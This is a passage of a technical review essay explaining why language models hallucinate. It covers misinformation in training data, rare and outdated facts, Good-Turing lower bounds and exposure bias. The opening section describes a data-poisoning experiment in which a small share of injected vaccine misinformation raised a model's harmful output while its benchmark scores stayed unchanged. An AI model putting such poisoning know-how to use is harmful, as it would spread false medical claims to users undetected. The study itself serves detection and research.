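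Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, adds that the harmful output came in response to adversarial prompts. The review also reports no change in the model's scores on standard language benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem.

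The false articles supplied only one token in 100,000, but they all concerned vaccines. If text about vaccines made up one ten-thousandth of the corpus, about a tenth of that text would be misinformation. The proportion of text on a subject that is false probably predicts theiẹffect of the misinformation better than its share of the whole corpus does. The narrow subject also helps explain why scores on general benchmarks stayed the same, since few of their questions would depend on what the model had learned about vaccines.

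The experiment supports the data explanation more directly than TruthfulQA does, because the researchers knew which false text they had added. The team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours, which also shows how quickly machine-written text can contaminate a corpus. But the increase in harmful output was fairly small, and adversarial prompts may bring out errors that ordinary questions don't. Articles written to mislead are also likely to be more consistent than the mixture of myths, corrections and careless mistakes on the web.

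### Filtering for quality and filtering for truth

If false text causes false answers, removing it should help. Developers do filter web text, but mostly by signs of quality that have little to do with whether each statement is true. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a filtered web collection and gave extra weight to high-quality sources, but the model still repeated most of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A quality filter can keep a well-written article that contains a myth. A filter that searched for the myth would remove that article, but it would also remove pages that debunk the myth, because they have to mention it.

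Lin and colleagues include Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, among the newer models that improved on their original results, and they describe its pretraining text as more heavily filtered towards high-quality, scientific sources. Gopher also differed from GPT-3 in size and in other parts of its training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the filtering contributed. Measuring that would require two models that differ only in how heavily their text was filtered, and a test of whether the one with more filtering makes fewer false statements or just has less information about the subjects of the deleted pages.

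Alber and colleagues also checked the model's answers instead of its training text, using a system that compared medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The system caught 91.9% of the harmful output, and about 19% of the passages it flagged were false alarms. Checking answers avoids examining billions of documents, but it requires a database that covers the subject, and a general chatbot answers questions on far more subjects than a medical database covers.

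Removing every false statement from web text would not prevent every model error. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a news item describes a paper by a Dr Kim without giving the author's nationality, and the model's summary calls the author "Dr. Kim from South Korea". A model could make this error even if the web text contained no false statements about anyone called Kim, because many true statements about Koreans with that name would be enough to create the association.

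### Errors that no web page contains

The data explanation works best for mistakes that many people share, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It predicts that a model will tend to give the same false answer however the user words the question, and Lin and colleagues found this when they paraphrased their questions. Someone with access to the training data could also search it for the false claim and compare how often the text repeats it with how often the text corrects it.

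When a user asks for research on a narrow subject, a model may cite a nonexistent article, giving it a plausible title, two real researchers as authors and a volume number. If that citation appears nowhere in the training data, the model can't have copied it from a website. Instead, it learned what citations look like from genuine ones and filled in the details with likely words. Deleting every false sentence from the corpus would not prevent this, because all the citations the model learned from could be real.

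GPT-3's answer to the multiplication problem is probably another error of this kind, since people don't commonly believe that 1241 times 123 is 14,812. The wrong answer about the mother of Afonso II of Portugal is harder to classify without searching the training text. Some website may have named Queen Urraca of Castile as his mother, or the model may have produced the name of a plausible medieval queen.

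One answer can also combine a copied falsehood with an invented one. *Generative AI and health misinformation* reports that models often add a causal explanation, in scientific-sounding language, to a false health claim. The claim may be common on the web even if nobody has ever published that explanation. Fact-checking the training data could make a model less likely to repeat the claim, but the model could still write a convincing explanation for another falsehood, including one in a user's question.

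## Facts that are rare, outdated or absent in the training data

True training sentences can still lead to false answers, as with the musicians' bands in the WikiBio example. A clearer case is a user asking for the birthday of someone the corpus never mentions. The best-fitting model gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365, so the date it writes will almost certainly be wrong.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

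### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Most facts appear somewhere on the web but are not repeated everywhere. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents in its training data. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, any document that mentions both Dante and Florence counts.

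TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

People who could read the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those with few, where it was already poor. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably accounts for a little of the drop.

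Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured rarity more easily, by counting monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. The largest version of GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly, compared with 25% for a GPT-Neo model with 20 billion weights. Larger models had mostly learned more about popular subjects, and on the 4,000 least popular questions GPT-3 answered only 19% correctly and the smaller model 16%.

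Both teams found that giving the model a retrieved passage helped most with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues also found that the passage was sometimes misleading, which could make large models less accurate on popular subjects.

Kandpal and colleagues also projected that, to match people on questions about rare facts, BLOOM would need over $10^{18}$ weights, more than five million times its actual number.

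### What current models store and what they can recall

Later models did far better than projected. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts. The three strongest gave at least one verified answer to all but 2.2% to 2.7% of the questions. But their answers were often incomplete, and the best open-weight model recalled the complete answer only 52% of the time.

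Rarity still matters, but apparently for a different reason. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they showed the model the article's text up to the answer and checked whether it could fill in the answer. To test recall, they asked questions without that text, in two wordings and in both directions (where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk).

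GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The table's recall figures cover only facts the model had stored.

| Result for Gemini 3 Pro | Least-visited pages | Most-visited pages |
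|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are now mostly a problem of recall. Their definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The same definitions applied to rare and popular facts, so they can't explain why recall was so much worse for the rare ones. A more serious limit is that any fact with a Wikipedia page is already fairly prominent, so the results provide little evidence about facts such as a private individual's birthday.

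A model that has learned little about a subject can write less about it instead of making more false claims. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how much models have learned about a subject (recall) and how much of their output is correct (precision). From the least to the most popular subjects, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% to 39%, while its precision rose only from 76% to 79%.

### Toronto and other strong associations

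When a model can't recall a fact, it may produce words that often appear near the subject instead, as when it names Toronto as Canada's capital. True sentences alone can cause this mistake, as with Dr Kim's invented nationality, because news reports, flight listings and sports results on the web mention Toronto and Canada together.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe such errors as a competition between a correct route to an answer and a more familiar one. Suppose a model gives 30% of the weight to sentences about capitals, which all point to Ottawa. It gives the other 70% to general associations with Canada, which point to Toronto 60% of the time and to Ottawa 10%. The probabilities are then

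$$P(\text{Toronto})=0.7\times0.6=0.42,\qquad P(\text{Ottawa})=0.3\times1+0.7\times0.1=0.37.$$

The model answers "Toronto" under greedy decoding, even though it has learned which city is the capital.

Training reinforces associations like these because they are often useful. In a sample that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand, a third of the documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer contained enough information to answer the question. Mallen and colleagues found that models could often guess a person's nationality from the name alone. But when asked about the colour of something obscure, models tended to give a common answer such as red.

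Hu and colleagues tested whether familiar associations still mislead current models. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because the phrase "special relativity" is closely linked to his name. On 2,925 questions, error rates for GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. For many of the questions they got wrong, the models answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately.

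The same thing happened with everyday choices. If a car wash is 50 metres away, many models advise a user who wants to wash their car to walk there, presumably because people usually walk such short distances. On 500 questions of this type, Gemini made 18 mistakes and DeepSeek made 182.

The experiments show that the models had the knowledge they needed and didn't use it. They don't prove that word frequencies were the cause, because the developers of most of these models don't publish their training data. The accompanying theorem doesn't prove it either, because it assumes that once the prompt has named two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't change the model's preference between them, which is close to assuming the result.

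### Facts that have changed

Old news reports that call Boris Johnson the mayor of London were correct when written, and they can outnumber newer reports that name his successor. Suppose a corpus assembled shortly after the 2016 mayoral election has 5,000 pages naming Johnson as mayor and 250 naming his successor. If nothing in the prompt indicates a date, the best-fitting model gives the new mayor a probability of less than 5%. A user who mentions the year may get a better answer, because the model can then favour the newer pages.

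If the change happens after the developer collects the training text, no wording will help, because no page in that text mentions the new mayor. The model needs a search tool, or its answer has to include a warning that the information may be out of date. Calderon and colleagues deliberately excluded facts that can change, so their figure of 95% to 98% doesn't cover this problem.

### A lower bound on false statements

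In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that some errors would remain even if the world never changed and every training sentence were true. They studied "factoids", plausible pieces of information that may be true or false. Their main example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a place called Salumeria last Tuesday. They call this arbitrary because a reader can't work out from other facts whether it is true. The proof covers only arbitrary facts, and not facts such as 572 being less than 120,523, which anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can check even if nobody has written it down before.

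It also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, let $g(y)$ be the probability that it generates factoid $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that real text states it. Let $B_z$ be the group of all factoids to which the model gives the same probability $z$. The model is calibrated if, for every such group,

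$$\frac{1}{|B_z|}\sum_{y\in B_z}p(y)=z.$$

Calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated, though not very useful.

Next, Kalai and Vempala needed to know how much of what people write is missing from the training data. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from real text did not appear in training. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Imagine removing one of the $n$ training statements and asking whether its fact still appears among the others. It doesn't if the fact appeared only once, which makes it a singleton. The share of statements that would have been new in this sense is therefore

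$$\text{singleton rate}=\frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{n}.$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass.

If a fifth of the facts in new text are missing from the training data, a calibrated model has to give roughly a fifth of its probability to unseen statements. A model that gave them zero probability would not be calibrated, because some of them do occur. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that fifth goes to false statements.

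For the full result, let $\rho$ be an upper limit on the ratio of true factoids to false ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\geq\;\text{singleton rate}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3\rho}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from satisfying the definition above. The term with $\rho$ allows for lucky guesses, which are more likely when there are few false alternatives. The last term allows for sampling error in the singleton rate and shrinks as the training data grows.

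This result shifts the data explanation from noise to sparsity, meaning that the data mentions many facts too rarely or not at all. Developers can reduce noise by cleaning the data, but checking every sentence for truth would not add the missing facts.

### A thousand birthdays

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. The other 800 repeat the birthdays of better-known people. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, so about 20% of the birthday statements a perfectly calibrated model generates should be false.

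The expected errors concern people who are missing from the data, and the 200 people indicate how many are missing. The model may have memorised the birthdays of all 200.

The 1,000 are statements, not people. If they were people, and 200 appeared once and 800 appeared ten times each, there would be 8,200 statements and the singleton rate would be only 2.4%.

The example is too small for a firm guarantee. At 99% confidence, the sampling term is 19.6 percentage points, which cancels almost all of the 20%. The term for lucky guesses is even larger, at 82 points however much data there is, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, which makes $\rho$ 1/364. This second term would be negligible for the tuna sandwich, which has far more false alternatives. Birthdays also fit poorly with the proof's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because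 knowing someone's birthday rules out every other date for that person.

### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues handles birthdays better, because it allows for prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. It starts from a different problem, classifying statements as valid or erroneous. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of errors.

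Let $A$ be the set of accepted statements and $e$ the classifier's error rate. Since each half of the test counts equally,

$$2e=p(\mathcal{V}\setminus A)+\frac{|\mathcal{E}\cap A|}{|\mathcal{E}|}.$$

The last term is the share of errors that the classifier accepts. The model gives each of these a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the term can't exceed the model's total probability of generating them.

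The other term is the share of valid text that the classifier wrongly rejects. If the model is calibrated, this is close to the total probability that the model gives to rejected statements. Part of that probability belongs to errors that the model also generates. The rest belongs to valid statements and is at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Adding the two parts gives

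$$\text{generation error rate}\;\geq\;2e-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the calibration gap, the difference between the probabilities that the model and real text give to accepted statements.

If the classifier has to guess on about a fifth of the test statements and gets the rest right, its error rate is about 10%. Doubling this gives a generation error rate of about 20%, as in the birthday example.

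For arbitrary facts with one correct answer each, Kalai and colleagues derive a new bound from the singleton rate. At 99% confidence, the bound is the singleton rate minus $2/364$ (for birthdays), a sampling term of $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples, and the miscalibration term $\gamma$. The table shows the bound when a fifth of the examples are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated.

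| Training examples | Sampling term | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 points | None |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The link to classification also applies to errors that don't involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out its reasoning, counts letters reliably. Unlike birthdays, letter counts follow a rule that a better model can learn.

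### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, though several other writers disagree. They describe a system that answers questions using a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated. The bound they prove applies to base models, because pretraining rewards them for matching the distribution of the training text. Later training can break that match, and OpenAI's measurements show that GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning. Deployed models can decline to answer, as some Claude models did on most of the SimpleQA Verified questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't decline more often because benchmarks reward guessing.

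Giving up calibration isn't enough by itself. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked at the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, $g(U)$. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\geq\;g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\delta|U|}\right),$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of unseen ones. If there are a million unseen statements for every true one, then at 99% confidence at least 99.99% of the probability given to new statements goes to false ones. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated. A model can avoid these errors only by sticking to statements it has seen or by declining to answer.

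The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no notion of truth based on meaning. If the training data comes from Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. Real models can also infer some facts that aren't in their training data, for example by guessing a person's nationality from their name. Kalai and Vempala concede that their assumptions may fail for partly predictable facts, and the bound probably overstates the error rate for such facts.

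Experiments support a general relationship between the singleton rate and hallucination, though not an exact formula. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used facts about films to train very simple models that predict each item from the one before. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the bound allows the hallucination rate to stay below the singleton rate when that happens.

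They also fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies. In one run with the smallest T5, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training made the model less calibrated and cut hallucinations by about 40%. With GPT-2, repetition near the end increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8% to 10%. These results complicate the usual advice to remove duplicates, but they come from small models and artificial data. Repetition could also teach a model to bring up the repeated facts too often.

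The theory does not explain invented citations, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala note that most publications appear in several places, such as reference lists, indexes and authors' web pages. Few of them should be singletons, so there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent them. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many details. The findings of Calderon and colleagues make a failure of recall another plausible explanation. Their storage test could help distinguish the two by giving the model the text that leads up to a real citation and checking whether it can complete a reference that it gets wrong when a user asks for it directly.

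## Exposure bias and whether errors accumulate

Gaps and falsehoods in the training data can explain a model's first mistake, and exposure bias is supposed to explain the mistakes that follow. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, when the model continues real text, and use, when it continues text it wrote itself.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described how an early mistake can put a recurrent network in a state it never reached in training, where it is more likely to make another. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch between training and generation "exposure bias" and warned that errors would quickly accumulate.

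The mismatch follows from how developers train the models. Researchers disagree only about how much harm it does and whether the harm grows as the text gets longer.

### Training a model on its own words

Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling. Before each prediction in training, the computer flips a weighted coin to decide whether the latest token in the prefix will be the true one or the model's own choice. At training step $i$, it keeps the true token with a probability $q_i$ that shrinks over time. One of their schedules is

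$$q_i=\frac{k}{k+e^{i/k}}.$$

With $k$ set to 1,000, the model receives the true token 99.9% of the time at the start, 50% after about 6,900 steps, and 4% after 10,000.

This raised the BLEU score on image captions from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 captioning competition. When they replaced true words with random ones instead of the model's own, BLEU still rose to 29.2, and CIDEr, another score, rose by more than half as much as with the full method. Some of the benefit therefore came from training on prefixes that contained errors of any kind.

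Scheduled sampling can teach a model the wrong next word, because it may replace words in the prefix with the model's own but still takes the correct answer from the original text. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the training sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the original is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again.

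Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that replacing words in the training text with the model's own samples can teach the model to ignore context. He considered texts of two symbols. Suppose half of the training texts read "Ottawa Canada" and half read "Paris France". If the first word is always replaced with one sampled from the model, it carries no information about the original text. After "Paris", the target is "Canada" half the time, so the best the model can do is ignore the city.

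With a replacement rate of 50%, the best-fitting model mixes the two situations. After "Paris" it gives "France" a probability of

$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75,$$

and "Canada" gets the other 25%, although no training text contains "Paris Canada". Ordinary training on the same texts would teach the model the right answer every time. Statisticians call a method inconsistent if it fails to recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposed another remedy, agrees that scheduled sampling is inconsistent despite its gains on some tasks. Huszár guessed that it worked in practice because developers stopped training before the model reached the bad solution.

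Ranzato and colleagues instead rewarded the model for the whole text it produced. Their method, MIXER, starts with ordinary training. The model then writes the last two or three words of each text itself, and the reward is a score such as BLEU or ROUGE. Training makes the model's word choices more likely if the text scores higher than expected and less likely if it scores lower. The model's part grows by a few words at a time until it covers the whole text.

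The table compares MIXER with ordinary training, scheduled sampling, and a method that feeds the model a blend of its most likely words but keeps the usual word-by-word loss.

| Training method | Headlines (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.0 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Scheduled sampling | 12.2 | 20.1 | 28.2 |
| Blend of likeliest words | 12.8 | 17.8 | 26.4 |
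| MIXER | 16.2 | 20.7 | 29.2 |

The last three methods all train the model on its own predictions. Only MIXER also rewards it for scoring well on the metric used in the test, and it was the only one to improve clearly on all three tasks. For headlines, the other two did slightly worse than ordinary training, so most of MIXER's gain there probably came from the reward. For translation, scheduled sampling achieved most of MIXER's gain without the reward.

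Neither score measures faithfulness to the source. In one example, the Greek prime minister warned that the country risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures, but MIXER's headline stated that Greece "does not take radical measures".

Developers now train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also scores complete responses that the model has written. Today's assistants have therefore had some training on their own prefixes, unlike the networks of 2015.

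### From one mistake to a hundred

The theory of accumulating errors comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert. A car trained to steer from recordings of a good driver has few examples of being near the edge of the road, so if it drifts there, it may fail to steer back. A language model trained with teacher forcing is in a similar position, and its experts are the writers of the training text.

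*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much errors can accumulate. For a text of $T$ tokens, let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability of a mistake at token $t$ when the prefix is correct, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. If mistakes have no effect on later tokens, the expected number of mistakes is the sum of these probabilities, $T\epsilon$.

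In the worst case, the model never recovers from its first mistake. The probability that this first mistake comes at token $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, and it can spoil that token and the $T-t$ tokens after it. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\text{expected mistakes}\;\leq\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\leq\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon.$$

The expert makes no mistakes by this standard, so the total is also the model's regret, meaning its extra cost compared with the expert's. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, apply the two limits to language generation:

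$$T\epsilon\;\leq\;\text{regret}\;\leq\;T^2\epsilon.$$

For an error rate of 1% and a text of 100 tokens, the limits on the expected number of mistakes are 1 and 100. The model would reach the upper limit, with every token wrong, only if it always got the first token wrong and never recovered. If the 1% risk applies equally to every token and the model still never recovers, the expected number is about 37.

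The lower limit is assumed rather than proven, because a model could in principle do better on its own prefixes than on real ones. How close a model comes to the upper limit depends on how well it recovers from mistakes. Ross and colleagues show that if a single mistake causes at most $u$ wrong tokens in total, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the system's own outputs create, the upper limit becomes $uT\epsilon$. If $u$ is 3, the example would have at most 3 mistakes instead of 100.

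They also offer a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections too. This works for a racing game, where a person can demonstrate how to steer back onto the track. For text, someone would have to supply the best next word after each flawed prefix, and Ranzato and colleagues note that a computer generally can't work this out. Scheduled sampling uses the next word of the original text instead, which is how it arrives at "walk walk".

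### The argument that long answers must fail

The best-known version of the claim comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. His social media thread, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, supposes that each token has a probability $e$ of leading outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

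LeCun concluded that training could reduce $e$ but not remove the problem, and that solving it would require models that don't generate text token by token. In September 2025 he was still telling a seminar that token-by-token models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate per token is 1%, and about every 700 tokens if it is 0.1%. At the 1% rate, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

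The algebra is right, but Miranda points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The formula treats errors as independent, so a mistake at one token doesn't change the risk at the next. It therefore doesn't describe accumulation, although it is often thought to. With a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token text has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes, whether a mistake spoils one token or every token after it as well. Recovery matters because an answer can contain a mistake and still end up right if the model corrects it.

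Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and a 20% chance of getting back on track at each token after that. In the long run, it is on track for

$$\frac{0.20}{0.01+0.20}\approx95\%$$

of the tokens, however long the text. Miranda suggests testing whether a model of this kind fits real systems better than the exponential formula, especially systems that check each step and retry when it fails, but reports no results.

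A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, has good arguments on both sides of whether errors accumulate. One participant observed that a model reasoning in writing can produce a wrong answer, then notice and correct it, so the chance of being wrong can go down as the text gets longer. Another had GPT-4 play chess against a strong program. GPT-4 played well for many moves, then lost track of the pieces and proposed three illegal moves.

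The same participant suggested that a model's ability to recover from an error depends on its training text. Web text contains many small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so models are trained on examples of continuing correctly after a slip. Scientific papers rarely include a mistake in reasoning and its correction, because their authors remove such mistakes before publication. By this reasoning, errors might accumulate in the argument of a long scientific text but not in its grammar.

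### What maximum likelihood optimises

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, question whether the training objective is biased at all. By the chain rule, the losses on the individual tokens add up to the loss on the whole text. If $P$ is the distribution of real texts, the average loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

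The first term, the entropy of real text, does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution $p_\theta$ is from the real distribution $P$, and is zero only if they match. Training that lowers the loss therefore brings $p_\theta$, the distribution the model samples from without adjustments, closer to $P$. A perfectly trained model would produce prefixes with the same distribution as real ones, so the mismatch would disappear.

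Huszár had pointed out that this divergence penalises some imperfections in a model much more than others. It averages over real texts, so it heavily penalises a model that can't produce one of them but hardly penalises a model that also produces nonsense. If a model writes nonsense 10% of the time and otherwise matches real text exactly, its divergence is only $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.1, for a whole text of any length. Huszár preferred the divergence in the opposite direction, which would penalise the nonsense severely, though he considered it impractical to optimise directly. On this account, models produce strange output because training minimises the wrong divergence, not because they practise on the wrong prefixes.

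Later theory supports He and colleagues if some setting of the model can exactly reproduce the source of its training text. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that maximum likelihood training can then avoid any growth of error with length. Suppose training uses 10,000 texts to pick one of a million candidate models, one of which matches the source exactly. With 99% confidence, the chosen model's average quality on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most 0.06 below that of real text, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 10,000.

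This doesn't contradict the older limit of $T^2\epsilon$, which assumes only an average error rate per token. Maximum likelihood measures how well the model fits the whole text, and this stronger information rules out the worst case. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the gap between the copy and the expert did not grow with longer tasks. Their results for text were similar but less clear.

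No practical model can reproduce all human writing exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that maximum likelihood can then produce a model whose error grows with the length of the text, even when a much better setting of its parameters exists.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give a simple case in which this happens without exposure bias. Suppose one text in 10,000 consists of 10,000 ones, and every other text is a series of 10,000 fair coin flips. The model has a single setting that affects both kinds of text. If that setting kept the coin fair, the model would be wrong only on the rare text. But its loss on that text would be huge, because a fair coin almost never produces 10,000 ones. Maximum likelihood training reduces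 this loss by tilting the coin slightly in all the other texts, from 50% ones to about 50.25%.

For a single token, the tilt is negligible. Over 10,000 tokens, it adds about 25 ones, half of the usual random variation in the total, so the distribution over whole texts is noticeably wrong. Each token in this example is independent of the ones before it, so mistakes in the prefix can't be the cause. Jiang and colleagues found a practical training method for simple models that makes the error grow with the square root of the text's length rather than with the length itself. A drop in quality over a long text is not enough to show that exposure bias caused it.

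### Swapping the prefix

He et al. measured how the prefix affects what a model generates next. They trained a Transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article it had not seen. They extended this prefix with either the article's real text or the model's own output, then had the model generate 20 more tokens. If exposure bias is serious, those 20 tokens should be clearly better after the real text, and the gap should grow as the prefix gets longer.

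One test compared the continuations with real text using BLEU and similar scores. Another measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human writing, so the team used a 16-layer model as a stand-in and trained a 4-layer model on its output. Crowd workers also rated continuations from 0 to 5.

The table gives the ratio between the results with real and altered prefixes. A ratio above 1 means the model did better with the real prefix.

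| Comparison with real prefixes | 20-token prefix | 60-token prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own prefix, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.001 |
| Model's own prefix, next-token probabilities | 1.019 | 1.011 |
| Model's own prefix, human rating of quality | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Model's own prefix, human rating of consistency | 1.038 | 1.033 |
| Shuffled prefix, BLEU | 1.059 | 1.102 |
| Shuffled prefix, next-token probabilities | 1.885 | 1.886 |

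When the model continued its own prefixes, its scores fell by about 1% on most measures, and the drop did not grow with length. The 3% to 4% drop in consistency is partly due to the ratings themselves, because a continuation may seem less consistent when it follows a muddled prefix.

Shuffling the words of a real prefix did far more damage at first, but the damage shrank as the model went on writing. He and colleagues concluded that language models can recover from errors in the prefix. They also gave a reason why exposure bias might be mild. It does most harm to a model that often writes prefixes it handles badly, but a model is most likely to write the kinds of prefix that were common in its training text, and it has had the most practice with those.

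A bad model can still get a low score on these tests. He et al. note that a model that ignores the prefix and picks each word independently would pass easily, though its output would be useless. Scheduled sampling pushes a model in that direction, according to Huszár's analysis, so a method might reduce exposure bias by making the model rely less on the words it has already written.

### Adding up the errors of GPT-2

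Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using GPT-2 with 117 million weights. It continued 20,000 Wikipedia extracts, starting from the first 50 tokens of each, up to a length of 512. As a stand-in for the true distribution, which they call $o$, the team used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The error after a given prefix is

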